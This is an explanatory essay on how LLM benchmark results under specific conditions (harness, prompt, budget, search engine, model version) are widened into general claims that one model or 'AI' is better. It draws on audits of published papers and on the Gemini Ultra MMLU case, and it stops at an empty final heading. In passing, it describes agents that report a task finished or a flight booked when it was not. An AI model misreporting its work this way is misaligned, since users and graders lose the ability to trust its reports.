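# How conditional benchmark results become general capability rankings

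## Conditional results, general claims and two kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each model gets a score, usually the percentage of tasks it completed correctly, and sorting the models by score gives a ranking.

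A test's *conditions* are everything besides the model that affects the score. They include the tasks, the prompt, the marking method, the inference budget (the text, time, steps or attempts the model may use during the test) and any software that connects the model to tools. A *conditional result* is a score or a lead established only under stated conditions, such as "model A got 62% of these 500 tasks right and model B got 58%, with this prompt and one attempt per task". A *general claim*, such as "A is the better model", names no conditions. *Overgeneralisation* means making a general claim from a conditional result that does not support it.

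Some general claims are well founded. If A beats B by a wide margin on every test anyone has run, listing the conditions each time would be pedantic. But readers can't tell from the sentence "A is better than B" whether it is based on a hundred tests or only one.

### What a gap of four points can mean

The scores of 62 and 58 are a hypothetical example from Zhu, Sun and colleagues' *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), in which two models are tested on the same agent benchmark. In an agent evaluation, the model acts over many steps, for instance by searching the web or editing files, and each action changes its next input. The *harness* (many papers say "scaffold") is the software that builds the model's text input, runs its tool calls and controls when to retry or stop. A model together with its harness is a *system*.

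Suppose both models ran in the same harness, with the same budget and scoring. Apart from chance, the four-point gap is then due to the change of model. The evaluator can say that A outperformed B in that harness, but A might not lead in another, because the shared harness may happen to suit A.

Now suppose each developer built and tuned a harness for its own model, so the scores compare two systems. A may be the stronger model, or A's engineers may have found a better way to summarise long histories and B would have won with the same help. The difference may not matter to a company choosing which product to buy, but it should matter a good deal to someone choosing which model to build on.

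The evaluator might also vary the conditions on purpose. Suppose A scores 62, 55 and 60 in three harnesses, while B scores 58, 57 and 58 (invented numbers). A leads in the first and third harnesses, but the second produces a *rank reversal*, meaning that changing a condition changes which of two models scores higher. B's scores vary by only one point, which might make B the safer choice for anyone who cannot pick the harness.

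Zhu and colleagues trace the ambiguity to two decisions that evaluators often leave unstated. The *candidate boundary* is the declared line between what the evaluator is comparing and the test conditions. The candidate may be the model alone, with the harness counted as a test condition, or the whole system. The *condition policy* is the declared rule on whether the evaluator holds the test conditions fixed or varies them. Two boundaries and two policies give four classes of comparison.

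| Question | Candidate | What happens to the harness | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model does better in a given harness? | Model | Every model runs in the same one | A difference between models in that harness |
| Which complete system does better? | Model and harness | Each system brings its own, under common outside rules | A difference between systems under those rules |
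| How sensitive is a model to its surroundings? | Model | The evaluator varies it over a declared set | The model's stability across that set |
| How robust is a complete system? | Model and harness | It stays as it is while outside conditions, such as the budget, vary | The system's stability across those conditions |

Rewriting the prompt can test the robustness of a model but not of a complete system, because the prompt is part of the system and changing it makes a new system. Zhu and colleagues compare evaluating models and systems to motor racing, where a test bench measures an engine and a lap time measures the engine, car, driver and tyres together. Both measurements are sound, but nobody should credit a fast lap to the engine alone.

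Some comparisons fit no row of the table. Suppose A's developer reports A's 62 and B's developer reports B's 58, each with an undisclosed harness, budget and number of attempts. The gap then combines any difference between the models with any differences in how they were tested. This seems to be common. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that evaluators rarely disclose the harness and almost never hold it constant across comparisons.

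Zhu and colleagues support the four classes with argument, not an experiment, and they acknowledge that the argument does not settle whether a benchmark measures the skill in its title, whether the marking is fair, whether the answers were in a model's training data, or whether there were enough runs. They also grant that a reference harness is not neutral and may suit some model families better than others. This affects the first row of the table, which looks like the cleanest comparison. Part of a lead in a shared harness may be *model-harness interaction*, the part of a score that comes from how well a particular model suits a particular harness.

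### How a claim widens

People usually get from a conditional result to a general claim in stages, and at each stage some limit drops out of the sentence.

An evaluation might report that model A scored 62 and model B scored 58 in a named harness, with one attempt per task and a limit of 100 steps. A newspaper or a launch post shortens this to "A beats B on the benchmark", which leaves out the harness, the prompt, the budget and the number of attempts. It also leaves out that the scores came from particular runs and might differ if those runs were repeated. To justify the shorter claim, an evaluator would need to rerun both models on the same tasks in the same harness, with nothing changed, and show that A's lead is larger than chance would explain. They would then need to show the same lead in other reasonable harnesses and at other budgets.

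The claim then passes from the benchmark to the skill, so that "A beats B on these 500 software repairs" becomes "A is better at repairing software". What drops out is the sample of tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has put a pair of names to this. NIST's *New Report*, a notice from February 2026, separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy carry more uncertainty, since a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. In the running example, with 500 tasks and the two scores treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 3.1 points, so a lead of four is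 only 1.3 standard errors. (Comparing the models task by task would usually narrow this.)

Statistics cover only part of that stage. "Similar questions" means questions like the ones in the benchmark, and all of them might share a quirk that real software repair lacks. Results from benchmarks of the same skill that other people built differently can help show whether this is a problem, as can performance in actual work.

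Next, people drop the skill from the claim and call A "the better model". A lead on every measured skill would support this directly. If A leads in programming and B in translation, the answer depends on how much each skill counts, which a software firm and a publisher would decide differently. The claim then needs a stated weighting and a reason for it.

In the last step, the claim no longer names a model and becomes "AI can now repair software" or "AI still cannot repair software". These two claims need different evidence. One system repairing software under disclosed conditions is enough to show that some AI system can do it, so this broad claim can be easier to support than "A is the better model". Showing that AI cannot do it requires a serious search over models, harnesses and budgets, and the next release may overturn the result. Both claims should include the date and the amount of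 human help.

These stages often go unnoticed because the number stays the same while its meaning changes. Zhang and colleagues describe people reading one agent score as a property of the model when they compare papers, of the benchmark when they track the field's progress, and of the agent when they decide what to deploy. They consider only the last reading well defined. That is right for a score with an undisclosed harness. When all the models use the same disclosed harness, the scores also support a narrower claim about the models, as the table above shows.

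### One question and one task

The older and simpler kind of test is the *fixed-input benchmark*, in which every model gets the same questions and a model's answers do not change what it sees next. In a multiple-choice chemistry test, for example, a script pastes each question into a template, perhaps with a few worked examples above it and an instruction to finish with a single letter. Another script searches the model's response for that letter, compares it with the answer key and records a one or a zero. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the parts of such a test as a prompt, a response and grading logic.

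Here too, conditions such as the prompt template, the worked examples, the length limit and the script that looks for the answer letter can each change the score. But each acts once per question, and an evaluator can give every model exactly the same prompt.

For an agent evaluation, the same guide describes a programming task in which the model must fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. In one possible run, the harness puts the task description and a list of tools into the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. The model requests the files in the authentication folder, and the harness fetches them and adds them to the context. The model edits one file and requests a test run. The test for an empty password passes, but the test for a missing one fails, and the harness returns the error message.

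From here, two runs can differ. One model reads the message and repairs the missing-password case too, while another reports that the job is done. Or the harness shortens long test output to save space and cuts the line that names the failing test, so even a careful model won't see it. At the end, the grader runs its tests on the finished code. It need not count the model's own report of success. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent reports that a flight is booked when the database may hold no reservation.

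*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, reduces a harness to three procedures. The first, $C$, builds the context from the current state of the run, $c_t = C(s_t)$, where the state includes the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. The model then produces an action $a_t$ from that context. The second, $U$, executes the action, collects the observation $o_t$ and updates the state to $s_{t+1}$. The third, $T$, checks the state and either ends the run or starts another round. An agent is then one model combined with one harness, and the score measures the combination.

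A fixed-input benchmark amounts to one pass through this loop. An agent evaluation may go through it fifty or several hundred times, so conditions that would hardly matter in a single pass can affect every round. Zhu and colleagues list many such conditions. Harnesses differ in what they keep when the history outgrows the context window, and in whether they repair a badly formed tool call, return it as an error or count it as a failure. Even identical model weights can produce slightly different text under different serving software, and one altered word may lead to a different tool call and so to a different observation.

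Some of these conditions are unrelated to ability. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of cooperating agents. In 26 of those runs, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then returned a final answer that no agent had written. A grader who saw only the final answers would mark all 26 as wrong.

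Zhu and colleagues accept that fixed questions can test whether a model plans well and follows instructions, which are prerequisites for working in a loop. But the evaluator has written every situation in advance, so fixed questions don't test how the model copes with situations that its own actions create. Agent tests are therefore still useful for a model that does well on paper.

### Why small differences can grow

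If a task takes 50 steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. At 97% per step, the probability is 22%, so a two-point difference per step becomes a 39-point difference on the whole task. In general, the chance of completing $N$ steps is $p^N$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each step right. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the task length at which success falls to a given level $s$, which is $\ln s / \ln p$. Success falls to 50% at about 69 steps when per-step accuracy is 99%, and at about 23 steps when it is 97%.

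The arithmetic is the same whether the two points separate two models or separate one model in a well-designed harness from the same model in a clumsy one. A change of harness can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose model A succeeds at 99% of steps in one harness and 98% in another, while model B succeeds at 98.5% in both. On single steps, A is half a point ahead in the first harness and half a point behind in the second, a difference few people would report. On 50-step tasks, A succeeds 61% of the time in the first harness and 36% in the second, compared with 47% for B in both.

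The formula makes two strong assumptions: each step has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, and errors are never corrected. Agents violate both assumptions, with opposite effects.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether past errors affect later accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, told them at each turn which word to look up, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then altered the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models that had made mistakes were more likely to make further ones, so success on a long task can be less likely than $p^N$ implies. Models that reason at length before each answer mostly did not show this effect. If an evaluator can switch such reasoning on or off, the way errors accumulate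 depends partly on the test settings.

Recovery has the opposite effect. Wang, Wen and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. They chose the parameters for illustration, but the size of the change matters because a harness that runs checks and returns clear error messages presumably raises the chance of recovery.

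How often real agents recover is harder to say. The same researchers examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. But a sample of failures excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and succeeded, and the annotator was a language model.

It is also unclear whether the failure rate stays constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it does, using data on how success falls as tasks take humans longer. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Ord has since concluded that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curves cannot establish which view is right. If tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, the hard ones fail early and the easy ones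 remain, so the average failure rate falls even when the rate within each task never changes. Zhao also ran four preregistered experiments on two open models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps that the short and long versions shared. A step may be harder because it belongs to a longer task, and a per-step rate from short tasks would then be a poor guide to long ones. The figures of 61% and 22% illustrate how much small differences can come to matter, but they do not predict the performance of any actual agent.

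### When the environment moves

When agents search the live web, their scores also depend on the state of the web, which nobody controls. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 hard fact-finding questions with short, checkable answers, and agents usually take it on the live web. Two agents that take it a month apart face different pages and perhaps a different search engine. *TimeWarp* (2026), which introduces a test of web agents on older versions of websites, notes that live results are also hard to reproduce because correct answers change and sites put up barriers against automated visitors. Searches can also return material about the benchmark. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes searches that return pages naming the benchmark, pages with the context of a question and pages with the answer.

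*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. It kept the 830 questions for which human annotators could confirm that the collection held the full evidence. Every search returns the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of five documents. Because the collection is fixed, the researchers could change only the search engine. They used BM25, an old method that matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches meanings. The commercial models scored as follows.

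| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

GPT-5 and o3 lead with either engine, but the order below them changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from third place to last, and Claude Sonnet 4 rises from last to third. Gemini leads Claude by 39 questions with the first engine and trails it by 67 with the second, gaps of about 2.6 and 3.5 standard errors if the scores are independent. They are the most extreme pair in the table, which calls for some caution, but the luck of the questions is unlikely to explain both gaps. Each column is a proper comparison of models in a shared set-up, but whether Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Sonnet 4 on BrowseComp-Plus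 depends on the engine.

The gap between two models on the same questions can also depend on the kind of evaluation. Chen and colleagues put all the relevant documents straight into the prompt, which turns the agent task into a fixed-input one. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% correctly and the open model Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. When the models had to search for the documents themselves, using the better search engine, they scored 35.4% and 10.4%. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, compared with nearly nine for GPT-4.1. The models were fairly close when given the documents, so a reader who saw only that result would not have expected the much larger gap when they had to search.

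Even when a benchmark has a fixed collection, its questions can be run against a different one. *CORE* (2026), a study of search methods for agents, uses the 830 questions with the original documents and also runs BrowseComp-Plus questions against a collection of 553 million, so scores on these questions need to be reported with the collection used. A high BrowseComp score may also partly reflect what a model already knew, which makes it weaker evidence of skill at searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) presents evidence that agents often guess an answer from memory and use search only to confirm it. On questions about recent events, where models get less than 2% right from memory alone, the scores of searching agents drop sharply and their ranking changes.

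### Cost, and a prediction

The obvious remedy is to run every model in many harnesses, several times each, but this is expensive for agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 single-task runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight of that leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in fees, and each of those benchmarks includes only two harnesses. At that price, a grid of five models, five harnesses and three reruns would cost about $60,000. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran a grid of that shape, 8,025 runs in all, but they used 107 tasks and ran open models on their own machines. Evaluators who pay commercial rates have a strong incentive to use one harness and few repeats, which leaves it unknown how much the ranking depends on either.

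This suggests that agent rankings should depend more on test conditions than rankings from fixed-input benchmarks do. The harness acts at every step, small differences can compound, the environment may change between tests, and there are fewer runs to expose the problem. But compounding also enlarges real differences between models, and a harness that helped every model equally would raise all the scores without changing the order. Rankings change only when conditions favour some models over others by more than the models already differ. This happened below the top two places on BrowseComp-Plus, where some models swapped positions, while GPT-5 and o3 were far enough ahead to keep their lead.

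Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. They would be refuted by an experiment that crossed models with harnesses and found more variation between the models. The size of the effect is still open, since in the medical study the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. The prediction about rankings is more modest and could be true even if Zhang and colleagues are wrong. It fails if agents' rankings are as stable when the harness changes as models' rankings are when the prompt changes on a fixed set of questions.

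## Audits of published papers: how often conditions drop out of the claim

Researchers have audited many published papers, comparing each conclusion with the test behind it, to learn how often the claim is broader than the test supports. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) did this in *Frontier Lag* for studies that test language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning, along with a large group from other fields.

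### Conclusions about "AI" as a class

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". The search returned 112,303 records. They kept the 18,574 papers that reported a numerical result from testing at least one named model on an applied task.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and classified how broad its conclusion was. For example, "GPT-4o mini misdiagnosed a third of these cases" (an invented example) is about the tested model, while "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" is about language models as a class. To check the classifier, Gringras and Salahshoor independently labelled a sample of papers. They agreed fairly well ($\kappa = 0.76$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model settled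 their disagreements under Gringras's direction. This gave them 231 reference papers.

Measured against those papers, the classifier caught about 75% of the class-level conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others, so it undercounts. Given 1,000 abstracts of which 525 had class-level conclusions, it would catch 394, miss 131 and add 24 false alarms, for a total of 418. The raw share in the real data was also about 42%. To work back from a raw share $p$ to the true share $\pi$, one needs the catch rate $s$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

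$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.42 - 0.05}{0.75 - 0.05} \approx 0.53$$

Gringras and Salahshoor apply the same idea paper by paper and estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI as a class (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%).

"About half" is a safer summary than 52.5%, because that interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. The estimate is 50.2% with one coder's labels as the reference and 58.6% with the other's. Only two reference papers came from outside the five main fields, although such papers make up well over a third of the collection, so the correction for them relies on error rates measured elsewhere. Without that correction, the overall estimate falls to 48.5%.

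The share of papers with class-level conclusions is growing. In the uncorrected data, the odds of such a conclusion rise by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication, which would turn a share of 50% into 55% a year later. A classifier that handled newer abstracts differently could produce a trend like this, but it also appears in the hand-labelled papers, where the share rose from 42.4% for 2022 to 2024 to 59.9% for 2025 and 2026.

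The true rate of overgeneralisation could be higher or lower than half, because the audit covers only the last stage of widening, where "AI" replaces the model's name. The rate could be lower because some conclusions about AI may be justified. Finding the same weakness in twenty leading models from six companies gives a researcher decent grounds for a conclusion about current language models, but the classifier puts that abstract in the same group as one based on a single cheap model, a limit that Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge. The rate could be higher because the label misses other kinds of overgeneralisation. For example, "GPT-4 is better than Claude 3 at reading X-rays" counts as a conclusion about particular models, even if it comes from one prompt and 80 images.

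### Missing settings and old models

A class-level conclusion does less harm if readers can check the methods section to see what the researchers tested, but often they can't. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Among papers that tested such models, the setting was mentioned in 2.2% of abstracts (23 of 1,044). Full texts have more room for such details, but only 21.2% (111 of 524) included it.

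| Information | Share of full texts that include it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% |

These percentages come from the roughly 4,800 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve, about a quarter of the total, with medicine and education overrepresented. Reporting varied considerably by field, with 28% of medical papers dating the evaluation compared with 5% of programming papers. Leading journals seem to do better. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical papers from the top tenth of journals. Of those papers, 96.9% gave the model version and 50.9% gave the date of the queries, though fewer than half (49.1%) gave the exact prompt.

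The date matters because companies replace their models often. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the most capable model tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The tested model trailed by a median of 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. In the first quarter of 2026, the most capable model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

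The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap falls to 3.83 points if the delay was a year, and rises to 14.84 if there was none. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points, but these papers may have been written more carefully than the rest, so their gap may not be typical. Gringras and Salahshoor also report that the two coders disagreed more than the study plan allowed about which model was a paper's main one, and that they went ahead without the new round of human coding that the plan required. The gap stays positive under every definition of the main model they tried.

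They also counted papers with several problems at once. In the fields where one would expect a comparison with human performance, 8.9% of papers (790 of 8,921) met three conditions: the best model tested was at least 12 points behind, the researchers used a bare set-up or left out key settings, and the abstract drew a class-level conclusion with no human or professional comparison. A looser definition, under which either a class-level conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough, raises the figure to 36.8%.

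### Failures widen too

Overgeneralisation can make AI look worse than it is, as well as better. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with a plain prompt, no reasoning and no web search. The model does badly, the researchers conclude in their abstract that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Both claims omit the configuration tested, as a company does when it turns a narrow lead into "the best model".

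How much a weak configuration can lower a model's performance depends on how its shortcomings combine. If nine settings each reduce performance by a tenth and the losses compound, 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor offer this as an illustration and note that in practice settings interact and can make up for one another. But it helps explain why a researcher who makes several small compromises (an older model, a free account, no tools) could get results far below what was possible at the time.

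They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, and found no sign of this. The estimated difference was −0.29 index points (confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20), though the classifier's labels for positive and negative conclusions were somewhat less reliable than planned.

Even when the lag is equal, it weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones, because a better model can disprove the claim that AI cannot do something, and may have done so before the paper came out.

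### From the benchmark to the skill

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined the step from a set of tasks to the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure, which comes before the step from "this model" to "AI". The study started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. It narrowed these down to 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one, using GPT-4o mini for part of the screening. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

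Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", which have many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that specialists would widely accept. For the rest, people who agree on a model's score could still disagree about which skill it reflects.

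In 12.3% of the papers, the tasks were chosen entirely by convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they were chosen partly that way. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam is a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers. Only 17.1% of the papers used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and a standard error for the latter assumes that the benchmark's questions resemble a random draw from the wider population of questions. Nobody made such a draw for most benchmarks, so the usual error bar would understate the uncertainty.

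Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A paper introducing a new benchmark typically includes a table of scores for well-known models, but without such estimates or tests, readers have no help in telling whether a difference between scores is real or due to chance.

People can draw too broad a claim from even a good benchmark. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. But they have reservations about extending interpretations of its results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

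Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it includes nothing later than 2024. Bean and colleagues audited the design of benchmarks and did not check what other people later claimed from the scores.

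### How authors word their findings

An abstract can name the right model and still overstate the results. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such overstatement by comparing claims with evidence from the same paper. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Eight language models picked out the passages, tables and figures that supported each claim, then scored it from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models scored each claim once from the paper alone and again with each peer reviewer's comments. Adding the reviews raised the scores slightly, by 0.028 on average.

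James and colleagues then trained smaller models on these scores. They tested one by rewriting a claim from a published paper at different strengths while keeping the evidence the same. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the evidence was experimental and contained no proof. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and described the effect as one of several scored 0.1. Across the collection, higher-scoring claims contained more words of certainty and completeness, such as "guaranteed" and "fully".

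This is useful evidence that software can detect overstatement within a paper, but a poor basis for estimating how common overstatement is. James and colleagues set out to build a grading tool, and they included only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. Two human raters checked 30 of the claims, a small sample for validating ten thousand scores, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with the software's ($\alpha = 0.62$). The tool also looks for any claim worded more strongly than its evidence supports, and omitting a test condition is only one way to overstate a claim.

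Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how strongly about 34,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The comparison uses only the articles that received a score for all three sections, about 14,000. In six of the journals, which covered subjects from agronomy to electronics, the discussion was the most cautious section. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

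So people who read only the abstract will tend to take away a stronger claim than the discussion section supports. Thelwall is particularly concerned that chatbots with access to abstracts but not full articles may pass the stronger claim on to their users. This concern is also why a language model did all the rating. The study shows how one model interprets scientific prose, and human readers might see smaller differences or none. MDPI publishes all eight journals, and none is devoted to AI.

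Psychologists have studied *generics*, sentences that drop conditions through their grammar alone. A generic, such as "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning", makes a statement about a whole category without saying how many members it applies to or when. Maureen Callanan, a developmental psychologist quoted by UC Santa Cruz (2019), contrasts "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with the generic "What 5-year-olds do".

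DeJesus, Callanan and other colleagues analysed nearly 1,150 psychology articles for *Generic Language in Scientific Communication* (2019) and found at least one generic statement in the summaries of 89% of them. In TheScienceBreaker's *how scientists communicate*, DeJesus explains that the cues that make a statement generic are slight: a verb in the present tense instead of the past, or the lack of a modifier such as "under certain circumstances".

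In experiments, the same team found that readers considered a result more important when it was phrased as a generic than when it was phrased in the past tense or with a qualifier such as "some people". In some circumstances, readers also judged generics to be more conclusive and more widely applicable. Small changes in grammar can therefore affect how people interpret a finding, but the experiments used findings about people, and readers may respond differently to statements about software.

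Changing the tense may not solve the problem. *Generics in science communication*, a later study of laypeople, scientists and language models, found that laypeople judged past-tense conclusions to be considerably more general than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, much as they did with generics. "LLMs struggled with legal reasoning" may be hardly safer than "LLMs struggle". A sentence that names the model and the main settings at least gives readers a basis for generalising carefully.

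### Claims that one model beats another

None of these audits deals directly with claims that one model outperforms another. Gringras and Salahshoor sorted conclusions by whether they concerned a model or a class, Bean and colleagues looked at how researchers build benchmarks, and the studies of wording covered claims of all kinds. No audit appears to have taken a large sample of claimed leads between language models and checked how many the reported data support.

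The closest example comes from medical imaging, where researchers commonly present a new method and report that it beats the existing ones. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) covers papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference in the field, and estimates, for each paper, the probability that the first-ranked method's lead over the second was false. The probability exceeded 5% in more than 86% of papers on image classification and in more than 53% of papers on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

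In 86% of the classification papers, the data left more than a one-in-twenty chance that the reported lead was false, usually because the test sets were small. This does not mean that 86% of the leads were false. The method also accounts only for chance, so a lead that passes this check could still depend on a favourable prompt or a badly tuned comparison model.

It is unclear whether language-model papers would do better. Some of their benchmarks have thousands of questions, which makes small differences easier to detect. But leading models often score within a few points of one another, agent benchmarks tend to be small, and Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers include the statistics a reader would need. Auditors would have to record the two scores, the number of tasks, the number of runs and the settings for each model. Because papers seldom disclose these settings, auditors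 would probably have to exclude many as impossible to check, and the share excluded would also be worth knowing.

### Why authors do it, and whether they are wrong

Counting sentences cannot show why people wrote them. Gringras and Salahshoor mention that authors may sincerely regard the tested model as typical, follow the conventions of abstracts, or want attention. The study of how people interpret generics adds that such sentences are short, which helps when journals limit space, and that scientists may unconsciously tend to extrapolate. These explanations all predict the same abstracts, so examining more abstracts won't distinguish between them.

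*Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a systematic review of four leading medical journals, found generics in 76.6% of the texts from the *Lancet* and 11.8% of those from *JAMA*. Both journals publish clinical research for doctors, so subject matter alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Editing and house style are plausible causes, and if they are responsible, journals could change the habit. But the two journals may also attract different authors and kinds of study. A firmer answer would need an experiment, such as a journal requiring the model version and settings in a random selection of abstracts but not in the others.

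An audit of texts also cannot settle whether the wider claims are true. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, and they avoid calling any individual abstract wrong. They note that a study of models behind the frontier can still reach a true conclusion. A claim about all language models, drawn from one outdated model with its reasoning switched off, might hold for every model on the market even though the study did not show it. To find out, someone has to rerun the test with other models and settings.

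## Case studies: from a launch table or leaderboard to "the best model"

Nobody has counted how many claims that one language model beats another hold up, but a reader can trace a single claim from the test to the headline. Companies and benchmark owners often publish enough detail to show who left out a condition and at what point.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, Google presented Gemini Ultra as a rival to OpenAI's GPT-4. One of its main claims was about MMLU, a fixed-input benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Google's paper *Gemini* (2023) reported a score of 90.04% and called Ultra the first model to match human experts, whose performance MMLU's creators estimated at 89.8%.

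The team got this score with a method it labelled CoT@32, short for "chain of thought" with 32 samples. The model answers each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agree, the shared answer counts. Otherwise, the model's direct answer, given without written reasoning, counts. The team set the required level of agreement using a separate batch of questions. The older method, 5-shot, needs much less computation because the model answers only once, after a prompt containing five example questions with their answers and then the real question.

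| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| CoT@32 (the same, with a direct answer when the 32 disagree) | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 leads by two or three points with the first two methods, and Gemini leads by nearly three with the last method. Falling back on the direct answer raised Gemini's score by five points and did not change GPT-4's.

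The conditions dropped out in stages within Google's own report, which is the source of all these numbers. The main results table gives both models' 5-shot and CoT@32 scores, with labels. The text compares Ultra's CoT@32 score of 90.04% with an earlier best of 86.4%, which is GPT-4's 5-shot score. The abstract makes the claim about human experts without giving a method, although Ultra scored six points below the experts with 5-shot prompting.

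On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the team similarly wrote that Ultra's 94.4% beat a previous best of 92% obtained with the same prompting technique. But according to the labels in its table, Ultra's score came from a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4's 92% came from a fine-tuned model given five worked examples.

Ultra may still have been the better model. It led on most of the text benchmarks, though several times by less than a point, as on MATH (53.2% to 52.9%, with the same prompting). GPT-4 led by 7.5 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The team summarized its text results by saying that Ultra "outperforms all current models", a stronger claim than those results support.

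### Coding scores from one week in September 2026

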